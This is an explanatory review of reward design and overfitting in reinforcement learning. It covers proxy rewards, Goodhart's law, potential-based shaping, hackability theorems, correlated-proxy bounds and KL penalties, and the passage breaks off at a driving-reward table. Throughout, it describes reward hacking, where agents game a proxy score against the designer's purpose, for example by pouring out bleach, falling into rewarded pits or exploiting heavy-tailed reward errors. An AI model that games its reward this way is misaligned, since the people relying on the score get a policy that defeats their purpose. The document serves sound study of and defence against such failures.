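# Reward specification and overfitting in reinforcement learning for real-world decision tasks

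## Rewards, proxies and four kinds of overfitting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. It suits problems in which early choices change what is possible later, such as when to buy and sell shares, how much of a drug to give, or which video to show next. A designer writes a rule for scoring, and the agent searches for behaviour that scores well under it, without being told the right action. In most practical tasks the score is a noisy and incomplete stand-in for what people want, so the agent can score well while making bad decisions.

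### The decision problem

At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the reward function gives the agent a number, called the reward. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's latest blood pressure and lab results, the action might be a dose, and the reward might be one point if the patient leaves intensive care alive. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

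Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 received ten steps from now adds about 6 to the return. Because rewards add up, small recurring rewards can outweigh a single large one. At this discount, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20, twice as much as an immediate reward of 10.

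The proxy reward is the reward function the agent trains on. The true reward is the objective the designers care about, which they may never have written down or measured. Designers usually also have a task metric, which they use separately to judge the trained policy. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out that task metrics are often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent that almost never succeeds at first learns almost nothing from such a signal, so designers deliberately make the proxy differ from the metric by adding rewards for intermediate behaviour. This is called reward shaping, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes it as an extra term F(s, a, s′) added to the original reward, where s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state.

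A task metric can itself be a poor proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods in which language models write and revise reward functions. In one task, a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the paper's authors also watched videos of trained policies and rated whether the robot had done the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36). Two raters are very few, but the paper's explanation that contact force does not show on video is plausible.

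### Why real tasks are harder to specify than games

A board game comes with a score, but in other tasks the designer has to invent one. The mathematics limits the options, because reinforcement learning assumes that some single numerical reward, summed over time, ranks policies in the same order as the designer does (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022).

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from everyday driving aims, such as avoiding traffic and driving smoothly, and keep asking why each one matters until they reach four basic objectives: less time, less cost, fewer collisions and less discomfort. Time and cost are easy to measure. For collisions they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and for discomfort a passenger's satisfaction score. The collision measure is flawed, since an emergency stop that prevents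 a crash also produces a high peak acceleration.

Somebody must also decide how many minutes of delay a given amount of discomfort is worth. Shi and Knox would find the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of imaginary trips, using each answer to rule out the weights inconsistent with it. That works for one person with consistent preferences. If a passenger and a cyclist give opposite answers to the same question, no set of weights satisfies both, and choosing between them is not a technical decision. People outside the task are easy to forget altogether. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

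Feedback can also be a problem. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists nine obstacles, including long or unknown delays and rewards that are "unspecified, multi-objective, or risk-sensitive". A treatment's benefits may appear only months later, and a video service may never find out whether users were glad they spent the evening watching. Even when an outcome is measured, it may depend largely on chance. One profitable trade is weak evidence of a good decision, because the whole market may have risen that day. Such reward noise averages out over enough outcomes, unlike reward misspecification, which is a systematic difference between the proxy reward and the true one. But real systems are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous to experiment on, and good simulators are rare, so the averages often cover too few outcomes to remove the noise.

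### Four failures under one name

Statisticians use "overfitting" narrowly. A rule overfits when it matches the accidents of a finite sample and does worse on fresh data from the same source, and the problem shrinks as the sample grows. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, bring this meaning into reinforcement learning by splitting a policy's shortfall in two:

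shortfall = (best possible policy − policy learned from unlimited data) + (policy learned from unlimited data − policy learned from these data)

Each term is the return the policy earns. The first bracket is asymptotic bias, which no amount of data removes, and only the second is overfitting. In their analysis, they treat the reward as correct, and the bias comes from what the agent can observe and represent. Looser uses of "overfitting" can also be classified by whether unlimited data would fix the problem.

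**Exploiting a mistaken reward** fails the test. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as harmful "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and better learning can make the harm worse. Their paper established the name "reward hacking" for one version of this, in which an agent raises its proxy reward through behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. In another example, a designer notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well and decides to reward bleach consumption, so the robot pours bleach down the drain.

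The bleach story illustrates Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and some of the key ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969.

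The mistake can lie in the environment rather than the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. A simulated market with no trading costs would be an example of an environment with too few constraints. Profit is a sensible reward, but an agent could accumulate it in that market through thousands of trades that would lose money on a real exchange.

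**Fitting chance patterns** in a finite record, or in a handful of training environments, is overfitting in the strict sense. It can happen even when the reward is correct. The risk grows with the number of available policies. François-Lavet and colleagues note that with A actions and N distinguishable situations, there are at most A to the power N fixed rules. A trading agent that can buy, hold or sell and tells ten market situations apart has 59,049 possible rules. With twenty situations it has about 3.5 billion, and some of those will have done very well on any given stretch of past prices by luck. Giving the agent less information lowers this risk but raises the bias. Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on the sample as the proxy, which may be one reason people confuse the two ideas.

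**Pushing a learned reward too far** is a mixed case. When designers cannot write a reward, they can ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, then fit a reward model to predict their judgements. The agent then trains on the model's predictions. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes reward overfitting, where the reward model's predictions on new comparisons get worse with further training, from reward overoptimisation, where the policy's true reward first rises and then falls.

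Their smallest example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, and with option 3 only once. Under the usual model of noisy choice, they prefer option 1 to option 3 with probability 0.73. In the other 27% of cases, option 3 wins its only comparison. The reward model that fits the data best then gives option 3 an infinitely higher reward than option 1, so a policy that maximises the learned reward chooses option 3 and receives a true reward of 0.

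Zhu and colleagues note that, for a fixed pattern of comparisons, the fitted reward converges on the true one as the data grow. The error that remains with limited data is ordinary overfitting. But as the policy changes, so do the outputs the reward model has to score. Gao and colleagues think that most of the eventual fall in true reward comes from outputs unlike any in the model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that when data are the limiting factor, the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply it by only about 1.4. And if the judges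 prefer answers that merely look right, the comparisons themselves are wrong, and collecting more from the same judges repeats the error.

Booth and colleagues use **reward-function overfitting** to mean tuning the reward function to one learning algorithm, which can happen when designers adjust the reward by trial and error with whatever algorithm they are running. They define it in terms of learning contexts, each made up of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward function is overfit to some contexts if another reward function gives a worse task metric in those contexts but a better one across the wider range. For example, large rewards might prevent an algorithm with a high learning rate from converging, while an algorithm that makes more cautious updates still converges. This has the same structure as overfitting in statistics, except that each data point is an entire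 learning context. Testing the reward with a second algorithm might therefore reveal the problem, but training for longer in the same context would not.

The four kinds can overlap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes designers who write a reward that works in the training scenarios they have in mind. The agent later meets a new kind of terrain, where the same reward leads to unintended behaviour. One could fairly call this either a mistaken reward or a reward overfit to its training scenarios.

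### A pit worth falling into

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives a teaching example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal, in the opposite corner, is eight steps away and pays +10. Two pits lie four steps from the start. Each step costs 0.1, the discount factor is 0.95, and reaching either the goal or a pit ends the run. A pit normally pays −10. Suppose someone changes that to a positive number R. The two shortest routes then have these returns:

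Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

Pit: 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

They are equal at R = 7.774. With a pit reward of +20, the pit route returns 16.86, so falling in is the best available policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. This is reward hacking, and a better learning algorithm would only learn the same policy sooner.

With a pit reward of +5, the agent also ended up in a pit in all ten runs, but here the pit route returns only about 4.0, against 6.38 for the goal, so the agent did badly even on the reward it was trained on. It explored too little, because the pit is close and ends the run, and it seldom got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first misreading this case as reward hacking. It is not overfitting either, since an overfit policy would have scored well on the training reward.

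An observer who saw only the agent's path could not tell the two cases apart, but they need different repairs. At +20, the reward has to change. At +5, wider exploration should be enough, even though the reward for pits is still wrong. The +5 reward's best policy still goes to the goal, but the reward is "hackable" under a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, because it ranks falling into a pit above wandering forever and the original rewards rank them the other way round.

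The threshold also depends on the discount factor, which many designers think of as part of the algorithm. Without discounting, the goal route returns 9.3 and the pit route returns R − 0.3, so the pit route is better only if R exceeds 9.6. A pit reward of +9 is therefore a serious error at a discount factor of 0.95 but harmless at 1.

Jueng could settle the matter because a program can compute the exact best policy for a 25-cell grid. Nobody can compute the best policy for a stock market or an intensive care ward, so the evidence about causes there has to be less direct.

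### Families of remedy

Some remedies change the reward. Designers can derive it from stated objectives, combine several proxies, cap it, or learn a reward model from judgements or demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. Other remedies restrain the policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also distinguishes these two groups. Regularisation is a penalty or limit that keeps training from following the reward too far, often by keeping the new policy close to a base policy, which is an existing acceptable policy such as current medical practice. Closeness can be measured by action probabilities or by the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Other methods test the result. An out-of-sample test uses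 data or environments that were not used to train the policy or choose between policies. A backtest simulates a trading policy on past prices, and off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. Designers can also try a reward function with several learning algorithms, or monitor a running system with what Amodei and colleagues call trip wires, which are deliberate weak points that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them.

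## What can be proved about optimising a noisy or mistaken reward

Reward noise averages out over a long enough evaluation of one fixed policy. But training compares many policies and keeps the one with the best score, which tends to be one that got lucky. So even a reward that is right on average can mislead, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Systematic errors are harder to analyse, because every useful theorem about them assumes something about where the proxy goes wrong, and some of these assumptions are much easier for designers to check than others.

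### The winner's score

Suppose 50 policies all have a true value of zero, and each receives one score with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Every score is unbiased, yet the highest of the 50 is about 2.25 on average. With 1,000 policies, it is about 3.24. The expected maximum of N such scores grows without limit as N increases, but slowly, because it never exceeds √(2 ln N).

Real candidates differ in quality. Let their true values have standard deviation τ around an average of zero, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. If both are normal, the best guess at a policy's true value is

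expected true value = score × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each score towards the average. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the factor is only 0.083. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.04, so the winner of 50 policies scores about 2.35 but has a true value of about 0.19. Scoring 1,000 policies would raise the winner's score to 3.38 but its true value to only 0.28. Measuring fewer policies more accurately is much more effective. Averaging 25 independent runs for each of 50 policies cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.2 and raises the winner's true value to about 0.56, not far below the 0.67 of the best policy in the pool. That takes 1,250 runs, only a little more than scoring 1,000 policies once.

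When the noise is the same for every candidate, shrinkage changes the winner's expected true value but not which policy wins. It can change the choice when some policies have shorter records, and so noisier scores, than others. For example, a policy that scores 2 with noise of 1 has an expected true value of 0.17, while one that scores 0.5 with noise of 0.2 has an expected true value of 0.35.

Designers can estimate the shrinkage factor without observing τ by scoring all the candidates on two independent sets of data. Under these assumptions, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the factor. A correlation of 0.08 would be a clear warning. Designers can also simply score the winner again on fresh data, where its expected score is its true value. This works only once, because if the designer picks another candidate after a disappointing result, the fresh data have become part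 of the selection. Finance researchers quantify this problem for trading rules as the probability of backtest overfitting.

Shrinkage relies on knowing how the true values are spread. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) considers a growing number of separate decisions, each with its own noisy estimate, where the noise does not shrink as the decisions accumulate. When the spread is unknown, no decision rule can make the worst-case loss vanish. The lower bound on that loss is the largest value of t × P(noise > t), where t is the size of the true effect. A mistake loses t, and it happens when the noise is large enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. Large effects are rarely misjudged and misjudging small ones loses little, so the expected loss is greatest in between. With noise of standard deviation 1, it peaks at about 0.17, when the true effect is about 0.75.

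### The maximum inside Q-learning

Some learning algorithms repeat this selection at every step. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ in the next state s′)

Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth zero, and their estimates carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 1.54 on average, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the target for the previous state is 1.46 too high. This error carries into the previous state's estimate, and taking the maximum there adds more. If every state had ten such actions and the same level of noise, the overestimate would settle at 1.46 / (1 − 0.95), or about 29.

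In a small problem, the noise shrinks as Q-learning converges on the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls suitably. The bias matters when the data are limited, as with a fixed set of hospital records. The noise is greatest for actions that rarely appear in the data, so the maximum tends to favour doses that doctors seldom gave. If every value were overestimated by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) applies the fresh-data test inside the algorithm by keeping two sets of estimates from separate experience and using one to pick the action and the other to score it.

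### Shaping that preserves the best policy

With systematic error, more measurement no longer helps, but some changes to a reward are provably harmless. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a shaping reward of the following form without changing which policies are best:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as a rough guess at how promising the state is. Over a run, the discounted shaping rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels part of the one before, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

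They also proved that if the shaping reward has any other form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the best policies under the shaped reward are no longer best under the original.

For example, suppose a goal eight steps away gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, the discount factor is 0.95, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. Walking straight there returns 27.2, but stepping forwards and backwards forever returns 30.8, because the agent keeps earning the bonus and loses nothing when it retreats. If the shaping reward instead comes from a potential of −3 times the distance to the goal, both behaviours receive exactly 24 from shaping, and walking straight to the goal earns a further 7.0 for reaching it.

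This condition is the easiest in the field to apply because designers can check it by reading the formula. If a run stops in a state whose potential is not zero, the cancellation leaves a remainder that may differ between policies, so the potential should be zero wherever a run can end. Discounting also matters for trading agents, which often receive the daily change in the value of their portfolio as a reward. Those changes add up to final wealth minus initial wealth only if they are not discounted, so an agent that discounts them is no longer maximising final wealth.

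The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policy. The theorem also doesn't cover the policy an agent reaches after limited training, which shaping is meant to change.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Designers usually have only a proxy, and would like to know whether improving it could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ comes out in opposite orders:

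J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A tie under one of them does not count as a disagreement.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 for every room, even though their true values differ, is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

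These cases are safe only if the robot doesn't randomise its choices. If it can randomise, the proxy that ignores the kitchen also fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time (0.5 under both rewards) above always cleaning the kitchen (0 under the proxy, 1 under the true reward).

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some randomised policy, a non-constant proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all of those policies exactly as the true reward does. To calculate expected return, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, then add the results. These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure, so each reward function defines a slope over the space of occupancy measures. Unless the slopes of two reward functions point the same way, some change in the frequencies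 raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

Very few changes to a reward preserve the whole ranking of policies. Multiplying by a positive number and potential-based shaping both do, alone or combined. In a finite problem where every state is reachable, we can show by counting dimensions that no other change does, except those that leave each action's expected reward over next states the same. This remains true if we compare only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain all the small variations that the proof needs.

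For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists, although the only difference may be a tie between policies that the true reward ranks strictly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in their theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that gives them different values either agrees with the true reward or reverses its ranking.

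The same paper also covers the case where the reward is right but the simulator is wrong, as in a simulated market without trading costs, and the results are worse. On large sets of policies, a simulator that ranks policies differently from reality almost always puts some pair in the opposite order. Even on a finite list of policies, there may be no imperfect simulator that avoids such reversals. The paper also gives a more useful result for designers who can tolerate small reversals. If the simulator's errors are bounded, planning over a short enough horizon keeps any reversal below a chosen size. Designers can check the error bound against historical records only for actions that someone has tried.

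Skalse and colleagues' main theorem assumes little beyond finite numbers of states and actions, so it applies widely, but it does not separate excellent proxies from very poor ones. Their definition calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if no training run would find those policies. In the paper's example, an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is not a practical concern. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating any policy trained on a learned reward before deployment.

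### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. That relationship can fail when an agent raises average speed in ways that human drivers do not, for instance by parking a car on a slip road so that motorway traffic never has to let anyone in.

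One definition of reward hacking requires a base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy's true reward is a natural threshold because anyone whose optimised policy earns less would have done better to keep the base policy.

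The bound also needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved. For two probability distributions P and Q, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ P²/Q − 1

It is zero when P and Q are identical. Here P is the new policy's occupancy measure and Q is the base policy's. If gains are measured per step (with discounting) and in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that

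true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus a leftover. Under the base policy, the leftover has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Changing the occupancy measure can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

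If the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, then at a divergence of 1 the leftover accounts for at most 0.44 of that gain, so the true gain is at least about 0.63. At a divergence of 9, the leftover could account for 1.31, which is more than the whole proxy gain, and the lower bound on the true gain falls to about −0.34. The true reward may still have risen, but the bound no longer guarantees an increase.

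For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the guarantee holds only up to a divergence of 1/(1 − r²), which is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5. By the same inequality, a gain of this size needs a divergence of at least 1, so at a correlation of 0.5 the guarantee covers only divergences between 1 and 1.3.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation:

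true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the worked example, this gives 0.90 at a divergence of 1 and −0.33 at a divergence of 9. It is much sharper than the other bound when the policy has moved efficiently towards higher proxy reward. But both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the sharper one does not extend the range in which a designer can be sure of an improvement.

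Neither bound covers actions that the base policy never takes, because the true reward for those actions could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. If a hospital's protocol always prescribes the same drug, its records support no guarantee about a different one. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists and uses only actions that the base policy sometimes takes, but no policy raises the bound above zero. In those cases, following the bound prevents reward hacking but leaves the base policy unchanged.

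The proxy gain in the formula is easy to measure. The divergence is harder, but it can be estimated with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty in their simulations. The correlation is the hardest to measure, because somebody has to judge the true reward on a sample of the base policy's decisions. If a reward model is fitted by regression and its mean squared error under the base policy is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9, but checking this still requires measurements of the true reward.

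Rare disasters are a particular problem for such estimates. A proxy might be perfect except that it ignores an event that happens once in 10,000 decisions and lowers the true reward by ten standard deviations. The true correlation is then about 0.995, and that small gap from 1 is enough for the bound to work. If the new policy causes the event 10% of the time, the bound allows for a loss of about one standard deviation, which matches the actual average loss. But a sample of 500 decisions has a 95% chance of containing no such event, in which case the designer would estimate a correlation of 1 and apply no penalty.

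### Why limiting changes in action is not enough

Many training methods penalise changes in the policy's action probabilities instead, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P × log(P/Q)

Comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures when each run is a single decision, as when a chatbot receives one prompt and gives one scored reply. When decisions come in sequence, small changes can accumulate. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time may differ little from the base policy at each step and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

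Laidlaw and colleagues prove with a four-state example that a small change in a policy's action probabilities can greatly change how much time the agent spends in each state. Two of the states serve only to give the proxy and true rewards the required correlation. In the third, the agent can stay or move permanently to the fourth. The true reward is 1 in the third state and −1 in the fourth, and the proxy swaps these values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that leaves the third state with probability 1% per step divides its discounted time about equally between the third and fourth states. A new policy that leaves with probability 2% spends about two thirds of that time in the fourth state, although the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the third state is only 0.004.

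As the discount factor approaches 1, the corresponding change in action probabilities shrinks towards zero, while the share of time in the bad state stays near two thirds. So any penalty on action probabilities that a designer fixes in advance will fail on some long enough task. The result holds for a wide family of divergences, scaled by any increasing function. A penalty could still work for one known task, but the designer would have to find the right strength by trial and error, without seeing the true reward.

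The chi-squared bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement here. With a correlation of 0.9, the new policy's proxy gain is 0.017 standard deviations, but the possible contribution from the leftover is larger, at 0.032.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Measuring KL divergence between occupancy measures would fix the problem of sequences, but it would still penalise a new policy too little for behaviour that was extremely rare under the base policy. The table shows the divergence when a new policy makes one outcome more common and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

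| Frequency under base policy | Frequency under new policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.78 | 8.5 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true reward plus an error. It shows that a KL penalty can be useless when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The penalty can fail because a policy can make rare events much more common with little KL divergence. For example, making a one-in-10,000 event a thousand times more common requires less KL divergence than raising an event's probability from 1% to 30%.

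Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that raises the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. This fails with an exponential tail, because the same approach requires a KL divergence of about 10 however far out the policy goes.

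If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy must have almost the same true reward. So some policies have enormous proxy rewards and negligible penalties but no real improvement. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since these policies perform roughly as well as the base policy. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence grow during training, in which case the true reward may grow too.

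The chi-squared penalty is much harder to evade. If the error has finite variance, no policy can move the average error far while keeping χ² small. In the example with errors above 1,000, χ² is about 100,000.

If the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. A similar result holds for selecting options with high scores, where the selected option is truly good if the error has light tails but owes its score to luck if the tails are heavy. The shrinkage formula assumes normal noise, so it falls under the favourable, light-tailed case.

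The independence assumption matters here, because an error that averages zero for every option is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution, scores for options with true values between −1 and 1 carry normal noise with a variance of 4, and all other scores are exact. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre options. The paper says the average true value of the selected options approaches 0 as the score cutoff rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because options with true values near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops helping.

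Designers can examine the tail of a reward, but not the tail of its error alone. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models and found distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards and found one so improbable under the base language model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence for a tiny gain. No such test covers the most extreme values, and the researchers note that real errors are probably not independent anyway.

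The assumptions fit trading badly because financial returns have heavy tails. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. If true losses have heavy tails, the first half of the argument also applies to them, so a trading policy can be very close to an acceptable one in KL divergence and still have a far worse expected return.

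### Low error, high regret

When designers learn a reward from data, they normally check its average error on more data of the same kind. A low average error does not guarantee that a policy optimising the learned reward will perform well. Suppose 99% of the data concerns an option worth 0.5, which the reward model scores correctly, and the other 1% concerns an option worth 0, which the model scores as 1. The model's mean squared error is 0.01, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses the rare option and gets 0.5 less each time than it would from the common one.

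The gap between the best achievable return and the return that a policy earns is called regret. The inequality behind the correlated-proxy bound also limits how wrong a learned reward can be about a new policy:

error in the policy's estimated return ≤ √(mean squared error × (1 + χ²))

In the example, χ² is 99 and the limit is exactly 1. So low error guarantees low regret only for policies close to the data. Maximising the reward tends to move the policy towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates, because the highest estimates usually include some upward error.

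Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this for rewards learned from human comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges choose according to a standard model of noisy choice. The fitted reward's average error over the comparisons in the data then goes to zero as the sample grows. Yet they construct problems in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. Both results hold because a pair that appears once among n comparisons has a weight of only 1/n in the average error, however wrong the fitted reward is about it.

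Their remedy is pessimism, which means the policy maximises a lower estimate of the reward that subtracts more where the data are thin. An option that won its only comparison no longer looks attractive, because the plausible range for its reward is so wide. With d features and n comparisons, the policy's regret is roughly proportional to √(d/n), as long as the data cover the best policy well enough.

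*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that pessimistic methods need data that cover only the policy they aim to match, while methods without pessimism generally need data that cover every candidate policy, including the bad ones, since any of them might be overrated. Nobody can check coverage of the best policy without knowing what it is, but a hospital could check whether its records cover a particular protocol it is considering. The paper also finds that covering only the policy to be matched is not enough for a common KL-based method, which fits the evidence that KL penalises rare behaviour too lightly.

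How designers fit the reward also matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting each numerical reward with predicting the difference between two actions in the same situation. Taking differences removes anything that affects both actions equally. For example, very ill patients have worse outcomes under any treatment, and a model that predicts outcomes directly may use its limited flexibility to fit severity. When the designer is choosing among a finite set of reward functions, the bound for differences has no term for misspecifying these shared effects. For rewards that are linear in known features, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better, because differences can be noisier. Their analysis of differences also requires at least two actions in the same situation. A language model can write several replies to one prompt, but a hospital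 record shows only the treatment the patient received.

Collecting new data while the policy improves can correct some errors, but does not always do so. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a hard case in which the agent observes only the total outcome of each run. In this case, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a reward model and then optimises it never converges on the best policy, even though it keeps gathering data. The paper's algorithm avoids this by searching over rewards and long-run values together.

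*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more encouraging guarantee for designers who start with a flawed proxy. In its method, people compare runs of a trusted reference policy with runs of the policy that is best under the current proxy, and their answers are used to repair the proxy before the next round. The total regret over all rounds stays within a constant factor of the bound for an established method that always chooses the most informative comparisons. This guarantee requires that the true reward is linear in known features, that both policies could still be optimal given the answers so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as the best available comparison. A designer can calculate how informative a comparison is, but only for the known features. If those features omit something people care about, such as a side effect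 that nobody recorded, the guarantee does not apply.

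## Studies of how people write reward functions

The harm from a mistaken reward depends on which mistakes designers make. Most of the evidence about these mistakes comes from published research on automated driving and from experiments in which practitioners write rewards for small simulated tasks.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from driving venues. They studied ten closely. Nine of the ten left out part of the problem definition, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a run, so the researchers wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details.

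"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
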